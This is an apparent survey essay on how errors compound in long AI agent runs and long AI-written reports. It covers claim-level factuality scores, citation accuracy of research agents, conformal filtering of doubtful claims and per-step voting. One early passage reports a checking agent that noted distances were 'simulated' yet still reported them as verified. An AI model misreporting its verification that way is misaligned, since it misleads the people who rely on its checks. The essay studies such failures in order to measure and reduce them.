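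They single out planning errors as especially harmful because these often come early and can turn a fixable mistake into one the agent can't fix.

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors behind 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. The earliest error that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. This doesn't prove that the risk is highest at the start, because they studied only failures and recorded the earliest relevant error in each. A constant error rate would also give early origins if it were high enough. Another limitation is that an AI model, Claude, located the errors, though its answer was within one step of the human's in 59% of the runs with human labels.

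An error can make a run fail even when the agents could, in principle, have undone it. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they soon got stuck again.

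### Whether correlated errors make failure likelier

If each step's error rate ε stays fixed, the lower Fréchet bound implies that the chance of at least one failure in T steps is at most Tε, however the errors are correlated. That chance therefore can't grow exponentially with T. Under this assumption, Khanal and colleagues can't be right that positively correlated errors make failure exponentially more likely than independent errors would. They argue that errors in different steps are correlated because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

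If each step of a two-step plan fails 10% of the time, the plan succeeds 81% of the time when the errors are independent and 90% of the time when the steps always fail together. In the second case, the formula in *Beyond pass@1* gives a success rate of at most 75%, which is too low.

The derivation's first step is correct, because correlation does make the number of errors vary more from run to run. But as with the investor's report, this usually means more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many.

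A simpler explanation for their measurements is that individual steps are harder in longer tasks. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of the short runs and 25% of the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time for one error to cause another.

Whether success falls faster than the product rule predicts also depends on the unit of length. The model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks that take a person 30 minutes to two hours. Khanal and colleagues treat the longer tasks as four times as long, so the product rule predicts 33%. Four is about the right ratio for the number of tool calls in their software examples. But in human time the longer tasks are at least six times as long, so the rule predicts at most 19%, which is below the actual 22.2%.

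### Approving a plan step by step

Suppose a manager approves an agent's 100-step plan for moving a company's records to a new database because each step has a 98% chance of working. If any failed step ruins the plan and failures are independent, the plan has only a 13% chance of success. But suppose only five steps are irreversible, such as deleting the old copy, and the agent notices any other failure and can safely retry. The chance of success is then about 90%, and almost all of the remaining risk is in those five steps.

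This depends heavily on noticing failures. If one in ten failures among the other 95 steps goes unnoticed and ruins the result, the chance of success falls to about 75%. A manager with limited time should therefore check the irreversible steps and any steps that can fail unnoticed. Moving the deletion to the end, after a test of the new database, protects against both kinds of failure.

Dividing a long task into short segments helps if something checks each result and repeats the failures before the next segment begins. Khanal and colleagues suggest that restarting an agent for each segment would bring its success on the whole task close to its success on short tasks, but without such checks every segment has to succeed the first time. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of short tasks and 79.8% of the longest ones. At the short-task rate, four independent segments would all succeed only 74% of the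 time, which is worse than its result on the longest tasks.

A manager who approves each step also hasn't judged whether the steps will achieve the goal if they all work. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so restoring the agent's earlier state would have led it to repeat the mistake. The manager has to judge the whole plan too, and the best evidence is how often the agent has completed similar plans from start to finish.

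## Reports made of many claims

A report may still be useful if one of its claims is false, unlike a plan, which one failed step can ruin. Researchers therefore usually score long factual answers by how many of their claims are right, rather than by whether all of them are. They now also score *research agents* this way. These are systems that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations.

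### Scoring the share of supported claims

The best-known score comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A biography written by a model scores S/n if Wikipedia supports S of its n claims. A model's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it didn't decline to write.

FActScore can distinguish a text that is two-thirds right from one that is one-tenth right, unlike stricter methods, which gave zero to any text containing an error. In the original test, with biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the AI search engine Perplexity 71.5%. Perplexity's biographies had about 41 claims each, so around 12 in a typical biography lacked support.

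FActScore also gives every claim the same weight and ignores omissions. Some later scores add a reward for length. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use one called F1@K, which combines the share of supported claims with S/K, where K is a target number of claims and S/K counts as at most 1:

F1@K = 2 × (S/n) × (S/K) / (S/n + S/K)

With a target of 40 correct claims, a flawless answer of ten claims scores 0.40, while an answer of 40 claims with two errors scores 0.95. This scoring suits a reader who wants a lot of information, but not one who needs every claim to be right.

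The scoring software behind that paper builds a joint probability model of all the claims and the passages that support or contradict them. The model could in principle estimate the chance that every claim is true, but the software calculates a separate probability for each claim, and the score counts the supported claims.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human scores. But an accurate average doesn't require accurate verdicts on individual claims. Random verdicts came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score, because that score was close to 50%.

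### Few false claims, many flawed answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both the share of claims that are unsupported and the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. It covers eight systems that retrieve passages of law and then write an answer. The table shows results for four of them on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. BM25 and E5 are search methods.

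| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| BM25 with Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |

The GPT-5 system looks twice as reliable as E5 with GPT-4 if we count claims, but no better if we count answers, because its answers are much longer. When both use the same search method, Mixtral has a higher rate of unsupported claims than GPT-4 but fewer flawed answers.

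Errors also clustered. The GPT-5 system made 51 unsupported claims in 149 answers, an average of 0.34 per answer. If they had been spread independently, about 29% of answers would have contained at least one. Only 30 answers did, and half of those contained two or more. (Some of this clustering may just reflect length, since the longest answers had the most room for errors.)

Neither measure shows whether the main point of an answer is right. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of two answers to a question about how many planets there are. One gives nine, and the other gives eight but mixes up the positions of Earth and Venus. The same share of claims is correct in both, but only the first answer is wrong about the number of planets. The paper proposes giving important claims more weight. This helps to compare models, but a weighted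 average can still be high when the most important claim is false.

One can also test a report's conclusion directly. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes giving research agents files with planted false claims, then judging whether the report adopts those claims as its answer. A report that quotes a planted claim and rejects it passes this test. Someone who measures only the share of true claims can't tell a rejected claim from an adopted one unless whoever splits the text into claims keeps the attribution to the file.

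### Cited, supported and true

Checking a claim against its citation doesn't show for certain whether the claim is true, because the source may be wrong or a true claim may have a bad citation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report said the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly gave the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed, so the claim fails a citation check.

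A report may also accurately repeat a source that is outdated, disputed or one-sided, which is harder to catch. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks claims against the wider scientific literature, not only the sources a report cites.

A sentence with a citation may be no more likely to be supported than one without. In the 2023 biographies, Perplexity attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

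Research agents cite much more, with mixed results. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that between 40% and 80% of these agents' citations pointed to a source that supported the statement. They put 303 questions to nine search and research systems in August 2025. For each answer, they recorded which statements cited which sources and used an AI judge to determine which sources supported which statements. From this they calculated the accuracy of the citations and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the answer cites one for them.

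The two measures can differ a lot. You.com's research agent had a citation accuracy of 72%, but 75% of its relevant statements had no support in any of its listed sources. GPT-5's research mode did best, with a citation accuracy of 79% and 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported. Its reports were long, at about 142 statements each, so that still amounts to roughly 15 unsupported statements per report.

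The worst result, 97.5% unsupported for Perplexity's research agent, is hard to reconcile with the agent's citation accuracy of 58%, unless most of its correct citations were for statements the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's verdicts also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used another benchmark and reported citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. The figures clearly depend on the questions and the judge.

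Web search doesn't solve the problem on hard questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding that often need obscure information. Claude Opus 4.5, which was recent at the time, still had an error rate of about 30% with web search. A typical mistake was to cite a real paper for something it doesn't contain. For example, one answer said that the questions in the SimpleQA test cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time.

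### Claims that join several sources

Suppose one source gives a company's debt and another its yearly profit, and a report concludes that the company could repay the debt in three years. Both figures can match their sources while the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because the debt belongs to the whole group and the profit to one subsidiary. No single source contains the mistake, so checking the citations one at a time won't find it.

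Research agents seem to make more mistakes when they combine documents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems, each made of several cooperating agents. They checked a sample of up to about 200 outputs from each component against the material it had been given. Mistakes included invented claims and missing or incomplete citations. Components that extracted or summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of cases. In one of these systems, AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of cases.

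The components also ran on different models, so combining documents may not explain the whole difference. But a change to AI-Q suggests that combining them does contribute. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's combined notes with extracts from single documents, the share of claims in the final report that were supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four percentage points each, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

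Many claims that combine sources have no citation of their own. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces each claim back to the earlier sentences it depends on. If sentence 30 relies on sentences 4 and 11, the checker collects the citations from all three and checks whether the cited documents support sentence 30. This covers far more of a report than checking only the sentences with citations. It still leaves out claims for which the checker can't identify any support, which could easily include a recommendation.

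DEER scores a report's reasoning separately from its claims, using 50 report-writing tasks and guidance from experts in each field. OpenAI's research agent had the highest score for the integrity of its information, 7.14 out of 10, but scored only 5.29 for the soundness of its analysis. GPT-5 without web search scored 2.11 for information but did better than the agent on analysis, with 6.18. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because an AI judge scored the analysis while the information scores came from checking claims.

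### Where false claims enter

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the whole research process instead of only the final report. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions, 25 of which have no answer. They divided the visible work of six research agents into planned actions and claims, then compared the claims with the documents the agents had retrieved.

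Between 10% and 15% of claims were fabricated, meaning that nothing the agent had retrieved supported them. Another 7–21% cited the wrong document when a different retrieved document supported the claim. Zhan and colleagues chose most of the questions because they had caused many errors in earlier tests, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors came in the first third of the process. Zhan and colleagues inferred these links mostly from whether one false claim implied another, so if an agent independently made the same mistake twice, the first could appear to have caused the second. At most 1.8% of the agents' planned actions were based on an earlier false claim.

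The agents also relied heavily on what they found first, using fewer passages from later searches even when those searches returned more relevant documents. A false claim from an early source may therefore stay in the report even when a later search finds evidence against it.

Hirsch and colleagues found that 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the component that writes the report, which seems to show the opposite. But they count only errors that reach the report, and about 70% of that component's errors involved citations. An editor could catch many of these by comparing the final report with the agent's notes, but would have to check the original documents to catch a claim invented in the notes.

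### How much experts miss

Huang and colleagues tested how well people can check such reports. They recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge, had research agents write reports on questions from each specialist's field, and asked the specialists to judge about 40 claims per report. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right.

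Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error. If the specialists judged every correct claim correctly, they judged only 51% of the planted errors correctly. If they got every correct claim wrong, they judged 76% of the errors correctly. So they misjudged between about a quarter and a half of the errors, although they knew the subject and knew that the batch contained tests.

The specialists did much better when an AI checker helped. Whenever the checker disagreed with the current verdict, it had to present evidence, and the specialist decided which side was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy reached 90.9%. At that rate, four verdicts would all be right about 68% of the time if mistakes were independent.

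Checking is also slow. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims from ten answers. Huang and colleagues write that a single difficult claim can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. Most readers will therefore check only a few of them.

### Choosing which claims to check

Suppose the investor now gets a shorter report, with 40 independent claims that are each true with probability 0.95. It ends by recommending a loan, and the recommendation depends on four of the claims: last year's revenue, the total debt, the status of a lawsuit and the date of the next repayment.

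On average, two of the 40 claims are false. The chance that the report has no error is 0.95^40, or about 13%, but the chance that all four premises are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. The recommendation is therefore on much firmer ground than the whole report. (The 81% covers only the premises. If there is a 90% chance that a loan is wise given that all four are true, the chance that the premises hold and the loan is wise is 73%.)

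The investor has time to check ten claims and picks them at random. If exactly two of the 40 are false, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 44%

If a report of 40 claims contains two errors, an investor who checks ten claims at random will miss both errors more than half the time. The investor would have to check 31 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Random checks also do little for the recommendation, because on average only one of the ten falls on one of the four premises. If checks are perfect and the investor corrects every error they find, ten random checks raise the chance that all four premises are right from 81% to 86%, while checking just the four premises raises it to 100%. Even if a check catches only half of all false claims and never rejects a true one, four premises that pass are all true with a probability of about 90%, which is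 still higher than the 86% from ten perfect random checks.

The investor can find the premises by removing claims one at a time and seeing whether the recommendation still follows. As in Adams and Levine's method, a claim matters less if another claim could replace it. The investor might then start by checking the premises most likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues similarly choose claims for their experts by importance and risk.

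When errors cluster, random checks are still useful for judging the report as a whole. In the earlier example with 100 claims and two kinds of report, one report in ten was bad. If ten randomly chosen claims from a report all turn out to be true, the chance that the report is bad falls from 10% to about 2%.

The main objection to checking only the premises is that people reuse the rest. A colleague may copy the number of employees into a presentation, or another program may save all 40 claims in a database. If ten readers each base a decision on four different claims, each reader has an 81% chance that their premises are all true, but the chance that all ten readers' premises are true is back to 13%. A claim that was background in the first report may be essential in the next. Das and colleagues mention a court that imposed sanctions over a lawyer's filing that cited court decisions invented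 by AI.

The objection is strongest when a report goes into a shared database or has many readers, because nobody can predict which claims will matter. Checking every claim may be worthwhile in that case. Otherwise the investor can record which claims they have checked and against what source, so that the next person to use the employee count knows that nobody has checked it.

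## Thresholds that guarantee the whole set

When nobody can predict which claims readers will reuse, software can delete the doubtful ones until the rest are probably all true. In theory, requiring a confidence of at least 1 − δ/n for each of n claims keeps the chance that any remaining claim is false to at most δ, but this requires confidence scores that are accurate at levels such as 0.9995, and they rarely are. *Conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods, instead sets the threshold using outputs that somebody has already checked.

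### Any error or a share of errors

The software can limit the chance that an output contains at least one false claim (*any-error control*) or the average share of false claims among those it keeps (*share-of-error control*). The investor's 100 claims, each with a probability of 0.98, meet a 2% limit on the share of errors, but if errors are independent, 87% of such reports contain at least one. Any-error control is stricter at the same percentage limit. If at most 10% of outputs contain a false claim, the average share of false claims is also at most 10%.

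The investor's loan contract calls for any-error control, while someone reading for background can limit the share of errors and keep many more claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies any-error control to questions that need several documents. Its targets are for the documents to support every remaining claim in 90% or 95% of answers. *IntroConformal* (2026), for models that describe images, guarantees that at least 83% of the remaining claims are true on average. Every 12-claim description could contain two false claims and still meet that standard.

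*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the share of false claims in an output is harder to control than whether it contains any. Raising the threshold only removes claims, so it can't introduce a false one, but it can increase the share that are false. If an output has ten claims and the only false one has the highest score, a high enough threshold removes the nine true claims and raises the share from 10% to 100%. The basic conformal method requires that the risk never increase as the threshold rises, so controlling the share requires a more general version.

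### Conformal factuality

The best-known method for any-error control comes from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It has five steps:

1. **Split.** A model splits each output into claims.
2. **Score.** Each claim gets a score. One option is to ask the model the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers support the claim.
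3. **Find the lowest safe threshold.** People check the claims in a set of *calibration outputs*. For each output, the lowest safe threshold is just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. **Take the quantile.** With n calibration outputs and a target error rate of α, sort the n safe thresholds and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. **Filter.** In every new output, delete the claims that score below this threshold. A model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

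Suppose one calibration output has five claims. The true ones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Its lowest safe threshold is just above 0.6, which removes both false claims and the true claim that scored 0.5.

With 50 calibration outputs and a 10% error target, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the method uses the 46th smallest threshold. If nothing sets a new output apart from the 50 old ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. It therefore has a 46/51 chance, or about 90.2%, of being among the lowest 46, in which case the filter removes all the new output's false claims.

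This argument compares whole outputs, each represented by a single number, so it doesn't assume anything about how the claims within an output depend on each other. If errors cluster in a few bad outputs, the other outputs have low safe thresholds and the filter can delete less. The argument does assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the new output could just as well have been one of the calibration outputs.

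The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or random. With random scores, though, the filter would have to delete almost everything, because a false claim would often rank near the top. Good scores rank false claims at the bottom, so the filter can remove them without losing many true ones.

The number of calibration outputs limits how strict the error target can be. With 50 outputs, the target can't be below 1/51, or about 2%, and a 1% target needs at least 99 outputs. Checking that many long reports is a lot of work, but in principle a checker can work down from the highest-scoring claim in each report and stop at the first false one, because the claims that score lower don't affect the safe threshold.

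### Results on GPT-4's answers

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in labels by paid crowd workers. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google and for maths problems, about 75% of answers had no false claim before filtering. Filtering raised this by around 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims in answers to the Google questions and a tenth of those in answers to the maths problems.

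The deleted half often contained the most interesting details. GPT-4's biography of the Japanese voice actor Katsunosuke Hori gave a date of birth and several roles, including Gandalf in the Japanese version of *The Lord of the Rings*. The filter kept only the statement that he is a Japanese actor and voice actor known for anime and video games. It left no biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, only advice to use a search engine.

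In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got one wrong. The filter deleted that step and left the other two, so the reader had to work out the missing term.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser guarantee, under which at least 70% of the remaining claims in a biography must be true. They found that this let them keep only slightly more claims.

The guarantee covers the list of remaining claims, and extends to the final text only if the model that joins them adds nothing false. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the list along with the text so they can check the text against it.

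### Keeping a step with its reasons

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument even if every remaining claim is true. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example about points on a straight line. The first step calculates the slope from two of the points, the second from another pair, and the third begins "Setting these equal". The original method deletes the second step but keeps the third, which still refers to the deleted calculation.

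They therefore require *coherent factuality*, meaning that each step must follow from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o lists which steps each step depends on. At any threshold, the software removes the steps that score too badly, then every step that depends on a removed one. The rest of the method is the same as before, except that the safe threshold for a calibration output is now the one where the surviving argument is coherent and correct, both at that threshold and at every stricter one.

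A step's score can also reflect the later steps that depend on it. The version that did best at strict targets averages the step's own score with the median score of those later steps.

On maths problems, 90% of the filtered answers were correct in this stricter sense, with close to 80% of the claims kept. At 85% correctness, nearly 90% of the claims remained. Dropping unsupported steps after the original filter also gave coherent answers, but correctness often exceeded the user's target because more claims were deleted than necessary.

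A filtered answer may stop before the end, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without filtering, 28% of the model's answers were wrong.

| Target error rate of the filter | Wrong after completing separately filtered claims | Wrong after completing coherent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 18.8% | 14% |

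Coherent steps were the better starting point at every target. However, the problems came from Mohri and Hashimoto's set of 50, so the gap in the middle row is only about three problems. The guarantee doesn't cover the completed answers, because the model adds new steps after the filtering.

The method suits arguments better than lists. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the model produced nonsensical dependencies, including circular ones, because biographical facts such as birthplace and job don't follow from one another. GPT-4o also had trouble listing the dependencies in long arguments. The 90% guarantee still holds with a poor list of dependencies if people judge the filtered arguments directly, but the filter can delete more than necessary.

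*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar guarantee. For each calibration problem, its method finds the smallest group of steps that contains a false step, along with everything those steps rest on. It then sets the threshold so that the software rarely accepts such a group.

### What an average can hide

A 90% guarantee applies to the average output, so the software can fall below 90% on hard questions if it exceeds 90% on easy ones. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, ran Mohri and Hashimoto's method on medical questions with a target of 80%. The method removed every false claim from 84% of the answers with a low risk of false claims, but from only 73% of those with a high risk. With biographies, the figures were 85% for people whose pages get many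 views and 74% for people whose pages get few. An investor who mostly asks about obscure companies could therefore get much less than the guaranteed rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, but most users will calibrate once and keep the threshold. With 50 independently drawn calibration outputs and a 90% target, the threshold's true success rate has a 43% chance of being below 90% and an 11% chance of being below 85%. With more calibration outputs, the true success rate tends to be closer to the target.

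If new outputs differ from the calibration outputs, the guarantee no longer holds. A difference in length alone can void it. Suppose that filtered reports with 20 remaining claims are flawless 90% of the time, and the investor uses the same threshold for reports that keep 100 claims. If errors are independent, only 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the longer reports will be flawless.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the calibration data don't match the data being tested. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model relevant documents to answer from.) They used biographies, about 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 search questions. In one test, they set the threshold using either Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled items from GPT-4 or 50 queries answered by the model under test. With the GPT-4 items, the share of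 flawless outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest for maths. Some ways of scoring claims worked with one model but failed with another, so a developer can't rely on a particular score to solve the problem.

In their other test, Chen and colleagues used more convincing errors. They had a small model, gpt-5-nano, rewrite true claims into false ones that it judged it might have produced itself. They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with these false ones, and the share of flawless outputs fell sharply as the percentage rose. In the maths problems, even 10% caused a rapid drop, since changing a single number can make a step wrong without making it look odd.

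Adding distractors to the calibration set can restore the guarantee, but only if there are enough of them. When 25% of the test claims were distractors, calibrating with 10% distractors still left the success rate far below the target. Calibrating with 25% brought the success rate back up but left many more answers empty, because the scores couldn't separate distractors from true claims and the filter had to delete both.

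A change in how a developer uses the model can have the same effect as a change in the questions. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a developer who calibrates a model while it answers alone, then lets it read other models' answers before giving its own. The scores change because the model tends to go along with the others. Methods that correct for a change in the questions can't repair this, because the questions are the same.

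The guarantee also depends on the labels. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano to decide which claims were true, and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on 73%. The model was therefore as good a judge as either student, but "90% of outputs have no false claim" means that 90% have no claim this model would call false. Another judge might well call a claim false in many of the same outputs.

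### When an empty answer counts as correct

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. Suppose a filter meets its 90% target but leaves 60% of answers empty. All the errors are then in the other 40%, so up to a quarter of the non-empty answers could contain a false claim.

In Noh and colleagues' test on medical questions, Mohri and Hashimoto's method met all three targets but kept only 6% of the claims at the 80% target, 2% at 90% and 1% at 95%. With biographies it kept 2% at the 80% target, compared with around half in the original experiment. The two tests used different answers and different scores, so a developer can't predict from published results how much a filter will keep.

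Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim after filtering, and how many of those are entirely correct. They also measure whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. This matters to the investor because a filter might delete the claim about the lawsuit and keep the year of founding. The remaining claims could then all be true but not help the investor decide about the loan.

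Better scores would help, but larger models don't reliably provide them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the 32-billion-parameter model at leaving enough correct information to answer the question. For biographies, an even smaller model, trained to judge whether a document supports a statement, matched or beat the language models they compared it with. Giving the scorer the source documents helped more consistently than asking it to reason step by step.

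### Different thresholds for different questions

Some philosophers let the threshold for belief depend on context, and several recent methods do something similar. Ye, Pan and Li argue in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold is too lenient for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones, so they vary the threshold with the features of the prompt.

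Noh and colleagues calibrate the threshold separately for each group of questions, such as medical questions that ask for information and those that ask what to do. The guarantee holds within every group, as long as each has enough calibration outputs. A 10% error target requires at least nine outputs per group, and many more for a stable threshold.

They also change how the filter decides what to keep. Three models score every claim, and the software takes a weighted average. It then goes through the claims from the highest score down, multiplying the scores, and stops before the product falls below the threshold. If the scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the successive products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. (At the cutoff, the software sometimes keeps one more claim at random, to avoid being stricter than necessary.)

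The product would be the joint probability if the scores were accurate and the errors independent. The guarantee requires neither condition, because Noh and colleagues choose the threshold from checked outputs, as Mohri and Hashimoto do. A product has the advantage of reflecting all the claims in the set, whereas the original method lets a single high-scoring false claim determine an output's safe threshold.

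The table shows the share of claims that three methods kept on the medical questions. All three met their targets on average. The conditional method, by John Cherian and colleagues, adjusts the threshold to each answer.

| Target for flawless answers | Mohri and Hashimoto | Conditional method | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

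Part of the improvement probably comes from having three models score the claims, since Noh and colleagues also kept more claims when they used three models instead of one. Even so, their method kept only a quarter of the claims in biographies at the 90% target. The answers came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes should lose fewer claims.

Another way to keep more claims is to relax the target for some answers. With this change, the conditional method kept 26% of the claims in biographies, about as many as Noh and colleagues' method, but only 72% of the answers were free of errors instead of 90%. That may be acceptable for casual questions, but someone signing a contract needs to know the error rate in advance.

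Separate thresholds don't protect against a change in the questions. Noh and colleagues calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones, aiming for 80% of answers to be flawless. Only 65% to 77% were, depending on the group. Giving more weight to the calibration questions that most resembled the new ones brought the range to 75–84%. The group at 65% rose to 84%, but the group at 77% fell to 75%. At a 90% target, reweighting raised one group's success rate from 82% to 94%, but the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%.

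*CoFact* updates this reweighting as new questions arrive and bounds how far the actual error rate can be from the target. Both methods need data on the new questions, so they are more useful for a gradual change than for the first unusual question.

### Choosing among whole answers

Filtering can only shorten an answer. Emmenegger and colleagues instead choose among several complete answers, scoring each by the product of its claim scores. In their experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 20 answers to each prompt. The software discarded those whose product was below the threshold, then chose at random among the remaining answers and a standard "I don't know" reply.

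The standard reply, which declines to answer, always passes and starts with a 10% share of the probability. The software therefore declines 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass, 31% if five pass, 69% if only one passes, and every time if none pass. So it declines hard questions more often, whereas a filter would leave a few fragments of an answer.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on 682 people's biographies and 500 maths problems, and it met the target on both. For maths, the original filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Choosing whole answers gave complete solutions more often at high targets. Among the problems the software answered, the share of complete solutions also rose with the target, because answers with a high product tend to be right from start to finish.

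The results for biographies were less favourable. An AI judge rated the method's answers as more helpful and complete than filtered ones at strict targets when refusals were excluded, but preferred the filtered ones when refusals were included. The method's answers were also slightly less likely than filtered ones to be entirely true, because refusals count as correct and can offset errors in other answers. If the model knows little about a person, all 20 of its biographies may contain mistakes, leaving no good answer to choose.

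## Checking steps by voting, verifiers and proof checkers

If a task is long enough, every answer will almost certainly contain a mistake, so choosing among whole answers can't help. Models get single steps right much more often, so a program can instead choose among several attempts at each step before moving on to the next.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99% of them right would make more than 10,000 mistakes.

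For each move, the program gives the model a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program keeps asking, in separate calls, until one answer has k more votes than any other. (Majority votes on many related claims can produce a contradiction, but here each vote has a single winner.)

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If p is above 0.5, the right answer then wins with probability

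1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original series is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, so with p = 0.99 the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^k to 1.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step is wrong | Expected mistakes in the whole task | Chance of no mistake |
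|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes each step about 99 times less likely to be wrong, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same overall chance of an error. This takes few extra votes. If k is the required lead and p is the chance that a single vote is correct, a step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, which is 4.1 votes for a lead of four.

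Voting has to happen after every step, or nearly every step. If each call produced 1,000 moves at once, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and under the same model of voting the total cost would be about 23,000 times as high.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that was wrong about once in 1,000 steps when its answers were normal length. With a required lead of three votes, the program made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting, although nothing about it looked unusual.

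The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten of the very long answers was wrong, but they were too rare to raise the average error rate much. Discarding both kinds of answer mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. These double errors were more common than they would be if the votes were independent, and they are the errors that can make the method fail.

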